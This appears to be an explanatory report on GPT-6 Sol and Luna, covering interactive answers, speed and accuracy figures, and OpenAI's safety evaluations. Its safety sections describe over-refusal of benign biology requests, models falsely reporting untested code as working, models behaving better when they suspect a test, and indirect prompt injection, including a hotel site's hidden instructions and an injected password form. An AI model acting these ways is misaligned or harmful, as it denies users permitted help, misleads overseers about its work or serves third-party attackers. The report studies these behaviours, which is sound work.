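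Sources disagree about whether users can turn the visuals off completely. HWSW's *Színesebb-szagosabb lett a ChatGPT* (2026), a Hungarian report from the day after the launch, said users could switch Intelligent UI off entirely. A week later, Zazoom Social News reported that users could only reduce the visuals, even with "Layout and visuals" turned off. Komando also found in November that Simple mode can still show some visuals. The later accounts are more convincing because they agree with each other and describe the setting in detail, while HWSW mentions it in a single sentence.

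The Simple setting most likely instructs the model to prefer text. It doesn't disable the compiler, since some interactive parts still appear when Simple is on. The model probably follows the instruction most of the time but sometimes overrides it when it treats a chart as essential.

The more certain way to avoid interactive answers is to use Voice mode, Work or the Pro option, which don't support Intelligent UI. However, none of these is a convenient replacement for an ordinary chat.

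Companies have even less control over Intelligent UI than individual users do. Digital Matters looked for an administrator's switch and found none. An Enterprise administrator can block GPT-6 Sol, but that removes the new model along with the interactive visuals. An organisation that wants its staff to have GPT-6 without the visuals has to rely on each employee's settings or a written policy.

### What OpenAI hasn't explained

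OpenAI hasn't published how many extra tokens an interactive answer uses. The made-up savings description would probably take around 200, compared with about 20 for a sentence giving the balance. Users don't pay for the extra tokens directly, since an interactive answer counts as one message. But OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so even a small increase in the length of the average answer would be expensive for the company. An interactive answer can also save tokens if it replaces several follow-up questions, so without OpenAI's figures, outsiders can't tell whether the feature raises or lowers total token use.

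It is also unclear whether the generated tools run on the user's device or on OpenAI's servers. If a calculator runs on the device, a salary or medical measurement entered into it doesn't reach OpenAI unless the app sends it. Security also depends on how the tools run. A system that only evaluates simple formulas can reject any other input, but one that runs code written by a model has to keep that code away from the rest of the user's account. OpenAI runs outside developers' interfaces inside an iframe, a walled-off section of a web page, but it hasn't said whether it does the same for the tools that GPT-6 builds.

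According to Digital Matters, OpenAI's help article on Intelligent UI says that checklists can keep their ticks when the user refreshes the chat, but that a component's state doesn't carry over to other chats. Komando found that sliders also reset in a new chat, and she advises people to take a screenshot of their result. OpenAI does automatically save the flashcards it introduced in September to the user's library. It hasn't promised the same for calculators, so someone who expects to need one again should copy the formula and numbers into a spreadsheet.

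## Does GPT-6 answer sooner and more accurately than GPT-5.6?

By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-6 starts answering sooner than GPT-5.6, but it doesn't necessarily finish sooner. The accuracy results are mixed. In conversations where users had reported factual mistakes, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made substantially fewer errors than their predecessors. On health questions, Luna improved on the test OpenAI considers most informative and Sol's score barely changed, while both models scored lower on two other tests. These accuracy results come from the September versions, so they are only indirect evidence about the models in Chat.

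### How a model can answer before it has finished thinking

GPT-6 can switch back and forth between thinking and writing within a single answer, which researchers call interleaved reasoning.

Suppose a tourist asks when the city museum opens on Saturday and which bus would get them there for opening time. An earlier model would look up the opening hours, use them to choose a bus from the timetable, and only then start to write. GPT-6 can write "The museum opens at 10" as soon as it finds the hours, and look up the buses while the tourist reads. The amount of work is about the same, but the tourist learns the opening time sooner.

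Some questions are harder to answer in parts. If the tourist asks whether a museum pass is worth buying, the answer depends on the price of the pass, the price of each ticket and how many museums they can fit in. The model could list the prices as it finds them, but it can't recommend for or against the pass until it has them all.

According to its October announcement, OpenAI trained GPT-6 to take the user's waiting time into account while avoiding filler and keeping the whole answer consistent. These aims conflict. Rewarding only an early start could teach a model to open every reply with filler such as "Great question, let me look into that", while penalizing every inconsistency would encourage it to wait until it was sure of everything, as the earlier models did.

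Consistency is the hardest of these to guarantee, because the model can't take back what the user has already read. Suppose GPT-6 finds the usual Saturday hours on the museum's main page, then ten seconds later finds a notice that the museum is closed this weekend. By then, it may already have told the tourist, "The museum opens at 10." An earlier model would have found the notice during its hidden thinking, so the tourist would never have seen the mistake.

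The model can then correct itself in the next paragraph, but that doesn't help if the tourist saw the opening time and put the phone away. It's worse if the model doesn't correct itself. What it has already written influences what it writes next, so a confident opening makes the rest more likely to agree with it, and the tourist could follow accurate directions to a museum that is closed.

When GPT-6 starts answering before it has finished working, it is safest to begin with whatever the remaining work is least likely to change. It can usually give a date from an official document first, but it should save a recommendation for later. OpenAI's figures for how soon GPT-6 starts answering don't measure how well it chooses what to say first, or how often it has to retract something.

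### What earlier research found

Researchers from Apple and Duke University tested this kind of training more than a year before GPT-6. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train models to alternate between thinking and answering on multi-step questions.

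Training rewarded the models for correct intermediate answers as well as correct final ones. For example, to say which river runs through the city where a certain composer was born, a model first has to name the city. A program can check the city separately, so the model is rewarded for naming the right one but not for writing an empty introduction.

The time to the first visible part of the answer was more than 80% shorter on average than for models that finished thinking before they answered. Accuracy also improved by up to 19.3%. Training used only question answering and logic puzzles, but the method also worked on harder tests of mathematics and science.

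These results make it plausible that GPT-6 can answer early without becoming less accurate. But Xie and colleagues used questions with checkable intermediate answers, which many ChatGPT requests, such as planning a birthday party, don't have. Their models also used no outside tools, so they never had to withdraw a statement because a web page contradicted it. GPT-6 may have to when it starts answering in the middle of a search.

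### What the speed figures measure

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Instant starts answering web-search questions 44% sooner, on average, than GPT-5.6 Instant. If GPT-5.6 took nine seconds to start, GPT-6 would take about five.

The 44% figure is an average for searches at the lowest reasoning effort. Without a search, Instant does little or no thinking before it answers, so there was little wait to remove. If a few very slow searches account for most of the saving, someone asking a typical question will notice a smaller improvement.

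The 44% isn't comparable to the 80% in the research paper. Xie and colleagues started with models that did a lot of thinking before they answered, whereas with Instant most of the wait is probably the search itself, and the model can't answer from a web page before reading it.

OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Extra High, the highest setting, starts answering as soon as GPT-5.6 Medium did and scores higher than GPT-5.6 Extra High on everyday agentic tasks. These tasks require the model to take a series of actions, such as searching several sites and comparing what it finds.

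This could change which setting people choose. A Business user who used to pick Medium because Extra High took too long to start answering can now pick Extra High without waiting longer for the first words. (Plus users can't, because their plan stops at High.) But the claim compares starting time with Medium and quality with Extra High, and doesn't cover finishing time. Extra High presumably still does much more thinking than Medium, but now does some of it after the answer has begun.

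The timings below are invented, but they show how much difference this makes.

| Invented example | Answer begins | Answer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks first, then answers | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Alternates, with no extra work | 5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Alternates, and has to correct an early statement | 5 seconds | 28 seconds |

In both the second and third rows, the answer begins 75% sooner, but it finishes no sooner in the second and later in the third. An advertiser could describe both as a 75% improvement in the time to start.

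Whether the user benefits from an earlier start depends on what they are waiting for. Suppose the answer is a 300-word explanation, which takes 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. With the earlier kind of model, the user starts reading at 20 seconds and finishes at 95. With GPT-6, they start at 5 seconds and finish at 80, as long as they never have to wait for more text. They save 15 seconds even though both models finish writing at the same time, because people read more slowly than the models write.

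Interleaving helps most with long explanations and least when the user needs one result that depends on everything else. For example, it saves no time if the user only wants a number that comes at the end, or a calculator that doesn't work until its last part arrives.

An answer can also finish sooner because it is shorter. On one set of health questions, the September version of GPT-6 Sol wrote 977 characters on average, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models wrote 200 characters a second, an invented speed, GPT-6 Sol would take about five seconds and GPT-5.6 Sol about nine. This saving is separate from interleaving, and the difference in length also affects the accuracy scores.

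### Factual errors

OpenAI separately tested the October versions, which are the models in Chat. Their system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers factual errors and health questions using the same tests as in September. The September results, in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compare GPT-5.6 with versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna that lacked the tuning for everyday conversation.

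To test for factual errors, OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a mistake, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer the same request. It then measures how often the reply contains any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user reported.

Both September models made substantially fewer errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and both were less likely to repeat the reported mistake. The improvement was largest at the lowest reasoning settings. That is encouraging for Chat, where most people use Instant. At that setting, the model has to get a date right the first time or leave it out, because it has no extra reasoning time to correct a mistake.

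Part of the improvement could come from shorter answers. If each factual claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 11 claims has a 20% chance. The share of answers with an error falls by about two fifths, even though each claim is as reliable as before.

GPT-6's answers to health questions shrank by about that much. OpenAI doesn't give lengths for the conversations with reported mistakes, so the effect there may be larger or smaller. Fewer errors per answer benefit users either way, but the reduction doesn't show that any given sentence from GPT-6 is much more trustworthy than one from GPT-5.6. To settle that, OpenAI would have to count errors per claim as well as per answer, as it did for the August models.

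The choice of conversations could also bias the comparison. If some of the reported mistakes came from GPT-5.6, the test includes questions that GPT-5.6 is already known to get wrong. A different model of the same quality would make some of its mistakes on other questions, so it would look better on this set.

GPT-6 also had fewer errors left to remove, because the August update had already cut them sharply. OpenAI's figures imply that if GPT-5.5 Instant had made errors in 50 out of 100 answers to financial, medical and legal questions, the August version of Sol would have made errors in 16 of them and Luna in 19. Even a large percentage improvement in October would therefore have prevented fewer errors than the August update did.

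OpenAI's factual tests, like its safety tests, use deliberately difficult prompts, so these percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

### Searching at the right time

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 is also better at deciding when to search the web, which affects both speed and accuracy. Unnecessary searches, such as looking up who wrote *Middlemarch*, waste the user's time. If the model answers from memory when someone asks who the current health minister is, it may name the previous one.

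The decision is difficult because the model often can't detect that its information is out of date. A question about visa rules looks the same whether the rules changed last week or ten years ago. The model has to estimate from the subject how quickly the facts tend to change and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Skipping an unnecessary search can save more time than interleaving does, because it removes the wait instead of filling it. The 44% figure may not include this saving, since it covers questions that involve a search. But answers could become less accurate if the model also skipped searches it needed. A fair test would use a mix of questions and record whether the model searched, how long the user waited, and whether the answer was correct.

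OpenAI also designed the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol to help the model make better use of the sources it found, especially for answers that depend on dates, numbers or rules. A model can find the right page and still give a wrong answer, for example by copying last year's price from it.

OpenAI has also tested the model on tasks that would normally require a search, but with the search tool unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention that it couldn't search. Without that warning, the user could easily mistake an answer from memory for one based on current sources.

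At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as the September version of GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. These are clear improvements, but how much they matter depends on the underlying failure rates. Drops from 16% to 1% and from 1.6% to 0.1% are both sixteenfold, but hardly anyone would notice the second. OpenAI also ran the test without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage the behaviour being tested, and most Chat users use far less than maximum effort.

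### Health questions

HealthBench is a set of tests in which a grader checks a model's answer against a list of what it should include or avoid. HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. HealthBench Hard contains the hardest conversations in the original set, and HealthBench Consensus counts only criteria that several doctors agreed were important.

OpenAI's adjustment for length leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above that length and gains the same amount for every 500 below it. On HealthBench Hard, the rate is 3.92 points per 500 characters.

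The table compares GPT-5.6 with the September version of GPT-6. In each cell, the score for GPT-5.6 comes first.

| Test | Sol, adjusted | Sol, unadjusted | Luna, adjusted | Luna, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 → 60.8 | 64.1 → 59.5 | 55.7 → 60.8 | 59.8 → 61.2 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 → 53.2 | 55.6 → 47.1 | 55.8 → 54.5 | 55.4 → 50.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 → 30.1 | 31.1 → 22.1 | 32.0 → 31.4 | 31.4 → 25.4 |
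| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 → 96.2 | 95.3 → 95.8 | 95.1 → 95.9 | 95.1 → 95.6 |

Luna's gain on HealthBench Professional is the most convincing result here. Its score rose 5.1 points with the adjustment and 1.4 without it, although its answers were 37% shorter. Luna now matches Sol, a larger model that costs developers 20 times as much per token.

Sol's 0.3-point gain on the same test comes entirely from the adjustment. Its unadjusted score fell by 4.6 points while its answers became half as long. On HealthBench Hard, the bonus for short answers accounts for about eight of Sol's 30.1 points, and the score fell even with that bonus.

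OpenAI attributes the lower scores to brevity. The new answers cover fewer of the details on the graders' lists, and they are shorter than the answers OpenAI used to work out the adjustment. The adjustment may therefore give too small or too large a bonus, and these figures don't show what Sol would score if it wrote as much as GPT-5.6 does.

Both models improved slightly on Consensus, which suggests that the shorter answers keep the most important points. They are more likely to leave out secondary details, such as a less common side effect or a further question to ask the doctor. A clinician in a hurry may prefer the shorter answer, but someone who doesn't know what to ask next may have been better off with the longer one. Users can ask for more detail, but only if they realise something is missing.

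OpenAI gives HealthBench Professional more weight than the other tests because gains on it have better predicted gains on the company's unpublished tests. It considers the original HealthBench, which is more than a year old, close to the point where differences between top models are mostly noise. That is a reasonable argument for not worrying much about Luna's 1.3-point drop, but Sol's 3.8-point drop is harder to dismiss, especially since OpenAI links it to missing details.

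The models in Chat could score quite differently. On HealthBench Professional, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0, against 60.5 for the version in the table, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna scored 44.1, against 55.7. OpenAI may have tested them at different reasoning settings, which would explain some of the gap, and tuning for conversation may explain the rest. Either way, the 60.8 score is a poor guide to how well Luna answers a free user in an ordinary chat.

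### Independent scores

Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that only Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had published independent measurements on the day the September versions came out. GPT-6 Sol scored 48 on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. GPT-6 Luna scored two points lower than GPT-5.6 Luna on a separate index for coding agents.

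A one-point difference is too small to show that Sol had become more capable. Luna's poor result matters most to programmers, since a coding agent edits files and runs programs over many steps, and few people on the Free plan use ordinary chat for that. Artificial Analysis tested the September versions, so its scores don't cover the models in Chat or show how long a ChatGPT user waits for an answer.

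OpenAI had described the September release more ambitiously in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, where a section headed "A step up across the model family" includes factuality among the areas it lists. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a model can make fewer factual errors in everyday conversations without solving more of the difficult problems that tend to dominate a general index.

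Some of OpenAI's own results are also consistent with GPT-6 being more efficient than GPT-5.6 but about equally capable. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote about the same amount. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, by writing much more. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find flaws in large programs, the maximum scores were 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.3% for GPT-6 Sol.

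These tests involve breaking into software, which is very different from everyday tasks like planning a holiday, so they can't settle how the models compare in Chat. They do show why the reasoning setting matters in any comparison, since GPT-6 Sol can be the better model when both have to be quick and the worse one when both can take as long as they like. Most ChatGPT conversations involve quick answers. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Extra High beats GPT-5.6 Extra High is about slower reasoning, and an outside test of the October version at that setting would be useful.

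Digital Matters concluded that the main news in September was the price cut for developers. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, respectively. A cheaper model helps ChatGPT subscribers only if answers get faster or better, or if OpenAI uses the savings to raise their usage limits.

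## Which safety results improved, and how were they measured?

The GPT-6 models in Chat resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. They also give fewer unsafe answers to dangerous biological and chemical requests, and more often report when something stopped them from finishing a task. Sol improved only slightly on prompt injection, and both models stayed about level on cybersecurity requests. OpenAI published the results on October 7 in the models' system card, which also includes some lower content safety scores.

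In most of these tests, the model responds to a set of difficult requests and a grader checks each reply against OpenAI's policies. A score of 0.980 means 98% of the replies were safe. A safe reply doesn't have to be a refusal. If someone asks about a dangerous virus, the model can explain how it spreads and leave out anything that would help produce it.

OpenAI tests the model without the filters and monitoring used in ChatGPT. The results show how the model itself behaves, but in ChatGPT a filter may still stop a user who gets past the model's training.

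OpenAI uses a different method to estimate how often a model breaks policy in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it had the model replace the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counted the violations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy.

### What a "High" rating means

OpenAI rates its models on three abilities that could contribute to "severe harm": biological and chemical knowledge, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (doing the research that produces better AI). The *Preparedness Framework*, the policy behind the ratings, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

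The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and as below High in AI self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the same ratings. The ratings describe what a model could help someone do without safeguards, so a model can be High in biological and chemical risk and still refuse nearly every dangerous request.

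In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Critical means it could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, so it tests for High by having models work out why an experiment went wrong. The results below are for the September versions.

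| Test of laboratory knowledge | Level that suggests High | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Open questions about lab protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Errors in protocols written by experts | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Each model passed two of the four levels. The August versions of GPT-5.6 had each passed three, but OpenAI kept the High rating for GPT-6. That is sensible, because a model may do better than it did in the test if someone prompts it more skilfully or gives it better tools.

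In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the October version of Sol scored 82.62% on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Luna scored 44.66%.

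Sol's score probably overstates its ability, because the flaws are old enough that descriptions of them may have been in its training data. OpenAI also has an internal version of the test that uses flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On that version, the September Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time, Luna 0%, and GPT-6 Astra 31.5%. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. It also runs the Pro option in Chat, so the ratings for Sol and Luna don't cover every ChatGPT conversation.

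Tuning for conversation doesn't seem to have made either model worse at finding flaws. From September to October, Sol's score on SEC-Bench Pro rose from 66.3% to 68.85%, and Luna's rose from 34.2% to 48.50%. A different test setup could account for some of Luna's increase, but OpenAI should explain a rise this large because free users get Luna.

In AI self-improvement, the September versions did slightly worse than their predecessors at finding faults in difficult research code, a task that can take experienced researchers hours or days.

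### What OpenAI has to do because of the rating

A High rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also sets the thresholds and runs the tests itself.

GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Safety training teaches the models to refuse dangerous requests. Software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe replies in real time, and a slower system looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive abilities for people it has vetted, such as security staff who need to test their own systems.

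GPT-5.6 Sol has an extra layer of protection, a program that OpenAI calls an activation classifier. It monitors the model's internal state for signs of a dangerous subject while the model writes, and can stop the answer partway. OpenAI's July card mentions these classifiers for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. If GPT-6 uses the same arrangement, its free users have one less layer of protection than paying users. This may be reasonable, because Luna is also less capable.

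OpenAI estimated that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards, but it expected them to block some legitimate work too. A student whose homework question about network security is blocked can retry it on a less capable model.

### Jailbreaks over several turns

Some jailbreaks take a single message, but the harder ones develop over a conversation. A person might start with innocent questions, then try a different approach when the model starts to refuse. OpenAI simulates this with automated attackers that adjust their strategy based on the model's replies.

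A reply counts as a failure if it could meaningfully help someone do harm. OpenAI reports how often the model gives no harmful reply within a given "attack budget", the number of attempts the attacker gets. With a budget of 10, the model fails if any of its 10 replies is harmful.

Small differences in resistance matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose one model resists 98% of attempts and another resists 99%, and that attempts are independent. The first model has about an 82% chance of resisting 10 attempts in a row, and the second about 90%. For 100 attempts, the chances are 13% and 37%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who has found a weakness will keep using it, but this hypothetical example shows why a single success rate would be a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker.

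GPT-6 Sol and Luna both held out more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget OpenAI tried. Luna's result is especially good because it is a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to updated safety training, which included teaching the models to use earlier messages in a conversation to recognise a risk that no single message reveals.

OpenAI reports that both models scored slightly lower than their September versions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may be due to chance, but the test isn't precise enough to rule out a small decline caused by the conversational tuning.

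The comparison with GPT-5.6 is fairly trustworthy because the attackers adapt to whichever model they face, which avoids the bias of a fixed set of attacks built from an older model's failures. When OpenAI introduced this version of the test for Astra, it also used attackers that were quite different from the ones in training, so a model couldn't do well just by recognising familiar attacks.

At high budgets, however, the grader has to judge many attempts without a mistake, because marking a single harmless reply as harmful turns a success into a failure. OpenAI warned in July that results at high budgets vary more for this reason, and it described its jailbreak scores as "directional rather than definitive".

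### Prompt injection

In what OpenAI calls indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from a third party. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT to compare three hotels when one hotel's website contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to ignore the other two. If the model follows them, the hotel controls part of the answer, and the user probably won't notice. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override rules set by OpenAI or by the company that built the app.

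OpenAI tests both with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-Red searches for a message that makes the tested model disobey, and the score is the share of attacks that fail.

| Model | Indirect attacks resisted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | About 1 in 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, October | 95.80% | About 1 in 24 |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | 97.13% | About 1 in 35 |
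| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | About 1 in 476 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from OpenAI's September report, so small differences between them and the October figures may not mean much. GPT-6 Sol failed about a quarter less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna failed slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an older, larger model. All three failed far more often than Astra, with GPT-6 Sol failing about 14 times as often.

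Sol resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injection attacks and Luna resisted 99.79%. 鲍 describes the models' resistance to prompt injection as close to a perfect score, which is accurate for direct attacks but overstates their resistance to indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the greater danger to an ordinary user who asks ChatGPT to read web pages.

These percentages count each attack separately, unlike the jailbreak results. At Sol's failure rate, an attacker who made 25 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Gray Swan, an outside company, measured the effect of repeated attempts on Astra using 1,810 attacks. When an attacker had 15 tries at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the same test on the October models would be more informative than getting a more precise percentage from GPT-Red.

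OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks, so they should do well when GPT-Red tests them but may do less well against a person who tries a new kind of attack. OpenAI stopped using two older alternative tests because recent models had come too close to perfect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% on one of them, which hid instructions in the results from connected apps.

### Biological, chemical and cybersecurity requests

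OpenAI divides biology and chemistry requests into three groups. Severe requests seek help with something that could cause mass harm. Dual-use requests involve knowledge that both a legitimate scientist and an attacker might want. Benign requests are harmless but sound similar to the other two. The model should give safe replies to severe and dual-use requests and helpful replies to benign ones.

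GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 on severe requests, compared with 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would mean 20 unsafe replies per thousand such requests instead of 46. On dual-use requests, the score rose from 0.945 to 0.971. Luna also improved.

The September version of GPT-6 Sol scored even higher on severe requests, at 0.998, or 2 unsafe replies per thousand. Part of the difference may come from a change in the test, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score also changed between the two reports, from 0.943 to 0.954. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose while GPT-6 Sol's fell, so conversational tuning may have undone some of the September gain.

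The September results also show that the added caution led to more wrongful refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused about 11 in every thousand benign biology requests, while GPT-6 Sol refused 36 and Luna 42. A biology student is much more likely to get one of these refusals than an attacker is to be stopped by the improvement, but OpenAI can reasonably accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one severe harm.

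Scores on cybersecurity requests didn't show a similar gain. In September, Sol's score on difficult requests from real chats fell from 0.983 to 0.957, and Luna's from 0.986 to 0.951. OpenAI called these "modest regressions", but the share of unsafe replies more than doubled for Sol and more than tripled for Luna. 鲍 reports that in October both models scored about the same as GPT-5.6 on chats and on simulated tasks in which the model acts on its own. Either OpenAI reversed the decline in the two weeks between the releases, or it compared the new models with a different version of GPT-5.6.

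### Does the model admit when it is stuck?

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to fix a program and run its tests, but the tests won't start. If ChatGPT dishonestly says that everything works instead of admitting that the fix is untested, its reply is worse than no answer, because the user may rely on a program that nobody has checked.

OpenAI's "blocker deception" test gives the model a programming task in which it meets an obstacle. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention the obstacle. The failure rate fell sharply for both Sol and Luna compared with their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) uses the test again, so readers can compare results across releases.

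On the second honesty test, the one with the missing search tool, both models did better than their predecessors at maximum reasoning effort in October, as in September, by a statistically significant margin. Both also did better on tests of whether a model obeys restrictions, although neither obeyed them every time.

OpenAI picks tasks that are likely to elicit dishonesty, so the failure rates should be higher than in normal use. The September caveats about missing standing instructions and maximum effort also apply to the October search result.

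### When the model recognises a test

Safety tests can be misleading because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user.

OpenAI checks the model's written thinking for signs that it suspects a test. In September, OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol redo 50,319 programming tasks in a simulation. Its staff had originally given these tasks to earlier models. GPT-6 Sol's thinking mentioned the possibility of a test in 4.76% of the tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.83% for Astra. The figure was 0.75% when the earlier models did the original work. Since the tasks all came from real work, some of the suspicion was probably a reaction to details of the simulation.

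Sol also behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in this exercise. OpenAI counted 42 cases of more serious misbehaviour, against 66 for the older model, a drop of 36%. The drop was about 37% when OpenAI removed the tasks in which any of the models had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, which suggests that the improvement did not depend on Sol suspecting a test.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but it isn't conclusive. A model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, and OpenAI can't detect those cases. The exercise also used the September version in Codex, which is very different from someone asking Chat for a recipe.

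Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In October, OpenAI found that the models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection attack. A model that thinks a warning is an attacker's trick may ignore it and fail the test, even though OpenAI trained it to ignore hostile instructions. Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, and this problem will probably grow as models get better at noticing when something about a task is artificial.

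### Do any of the tests cover forms and tools?

None of the tests named in OpenAI's October card specifically covers the forms, calculators and other tools that GPT-6 can now build. The vision test, the closest by name, covers pictures that users send to the model, not what the model puts on the screen. Some ordinary test questions may have produced interactive answers, and OpenAI hasn't explained how a grader would judge them.

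This is a gap because an interactive answer can contain results that nobody sees at first. Suppose someone asks for a calorie planner. It opens at 2,000 calories a day, which is fine for many adults, so a grader who reads the answer would pass it. But if the slider goes down to 500, the tool will produce a starvation diet and a chart of the expected weight loss. A written answer to a request for a 500-calorie diet would probably include a warning or a refusal, but someone using the planner may be able to reach that diet without sending the model another message.

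Forms create a different risk. If hidden instructions on a web page led the model to add a box asking for a password, the box would look like the rest of ChatGPT, and many people would trust it. GPT-Red's indirect attacks test whether a model can be led away from the user's request, but a success rate averaged over many kinds of task doesn't show how often a model would build such a form.

OpenAI could test for both problems with methods it already has. It could run each generated tool at its highest and lowest settings and grade every result. It could also use GPT-Red to try to get an answer to include a form that asks for private information.

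## Why did some safety scores fall, especially for users under 18?

OpenAI attributes the lower scores partly to a flaw in one test and partly to a filter that the tests leave out. It also considers the violations on the adult tests borderline. These explanations make the results less alarming but don't fully account for them. The largest known decline was in the emotional reliance scores for users under 18, where the share of unsafe replies roughly tripled for GPT-6 Sol and rose even more for GPT-6 Luna.

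### How the content-safety tests work

OpenAI gives the model difficult prompts, many of them based on earlier models' failures, and a second language model grades the replies. As in the biology and chemistry tests, the score is the share of safe replies, from 0 to 1.

The tests for users under 18 have stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, so a reply can pass the adult test but fail the one for users under 18.

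Emotional reliance means unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose a 15-year-old writes that ChatGPT is the only one who understands them. ChatGPT can reply warmly, but it should also encourage them to talk to a friend, parent or teacher. It would fail if it promised to always be there and agreed that nobody else understands them.

OpenAI introduced its first test of this kind in October 2025, as part of a project with more than 170 mental health experts. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976. This shows that an update can change a score substantially in seven weeks, but these scores aren't comparable with the ones below because the test wasn't specific to teenagers.

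A score of 0.770 means that the model replied unsafely in about 23% of the test's difficult conversations, not that 23% of ChatGPT's replies to teenagers are unsafe. If one conversation in 10,000 resembled those in the test, to use an invented figure, a million conversations would include 100 difficult ones, and the model would give an unsafe reply in about 23 of them. OpenAI would need to know the real figure to turn a test score into a rate for ordinary use.

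The change in a score is more informative than the score itself. If the same model had scored 0.921, it would have given about 8 unsafe replies in the million conversations, so the number would still have roughly tripled. Tests built from old failures also tend to make a new model look better than it is, so a decline on one is harder to dismiss than an improvement.

### Which scores fell

The table compares the October models with the August versions of GPT-5.6.

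| Test for users under 18 | Model | August | October | Unsafe replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Sol | 0.921 | 0.770 | 79 → 230 |
| Emotional reliance | Luna | 0.927 | 0.734 | 73 → 266 |
| Sexual content | Luna | 0.984 | 0.904 | 16 → 96 |

Luna's unsafe replies on sexual content increased sixfold, though the decline in its score looks small on the 0 to 1 scale. In August, Luna had the best score of the five models OpenAI compared on this test. Its October score is lower than every score in that comparison except the original GPT-5.5 Instant's.

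Two other teenage categories already had fairly low scores before GPT-6. On age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, Sol scored 0.865 in August and Luna 0.857, so about one reply in seven was unsafe. Both scores were still well above the 0.725 that the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant received. On gore, Sol scored 0.872 and Luna 0.867.

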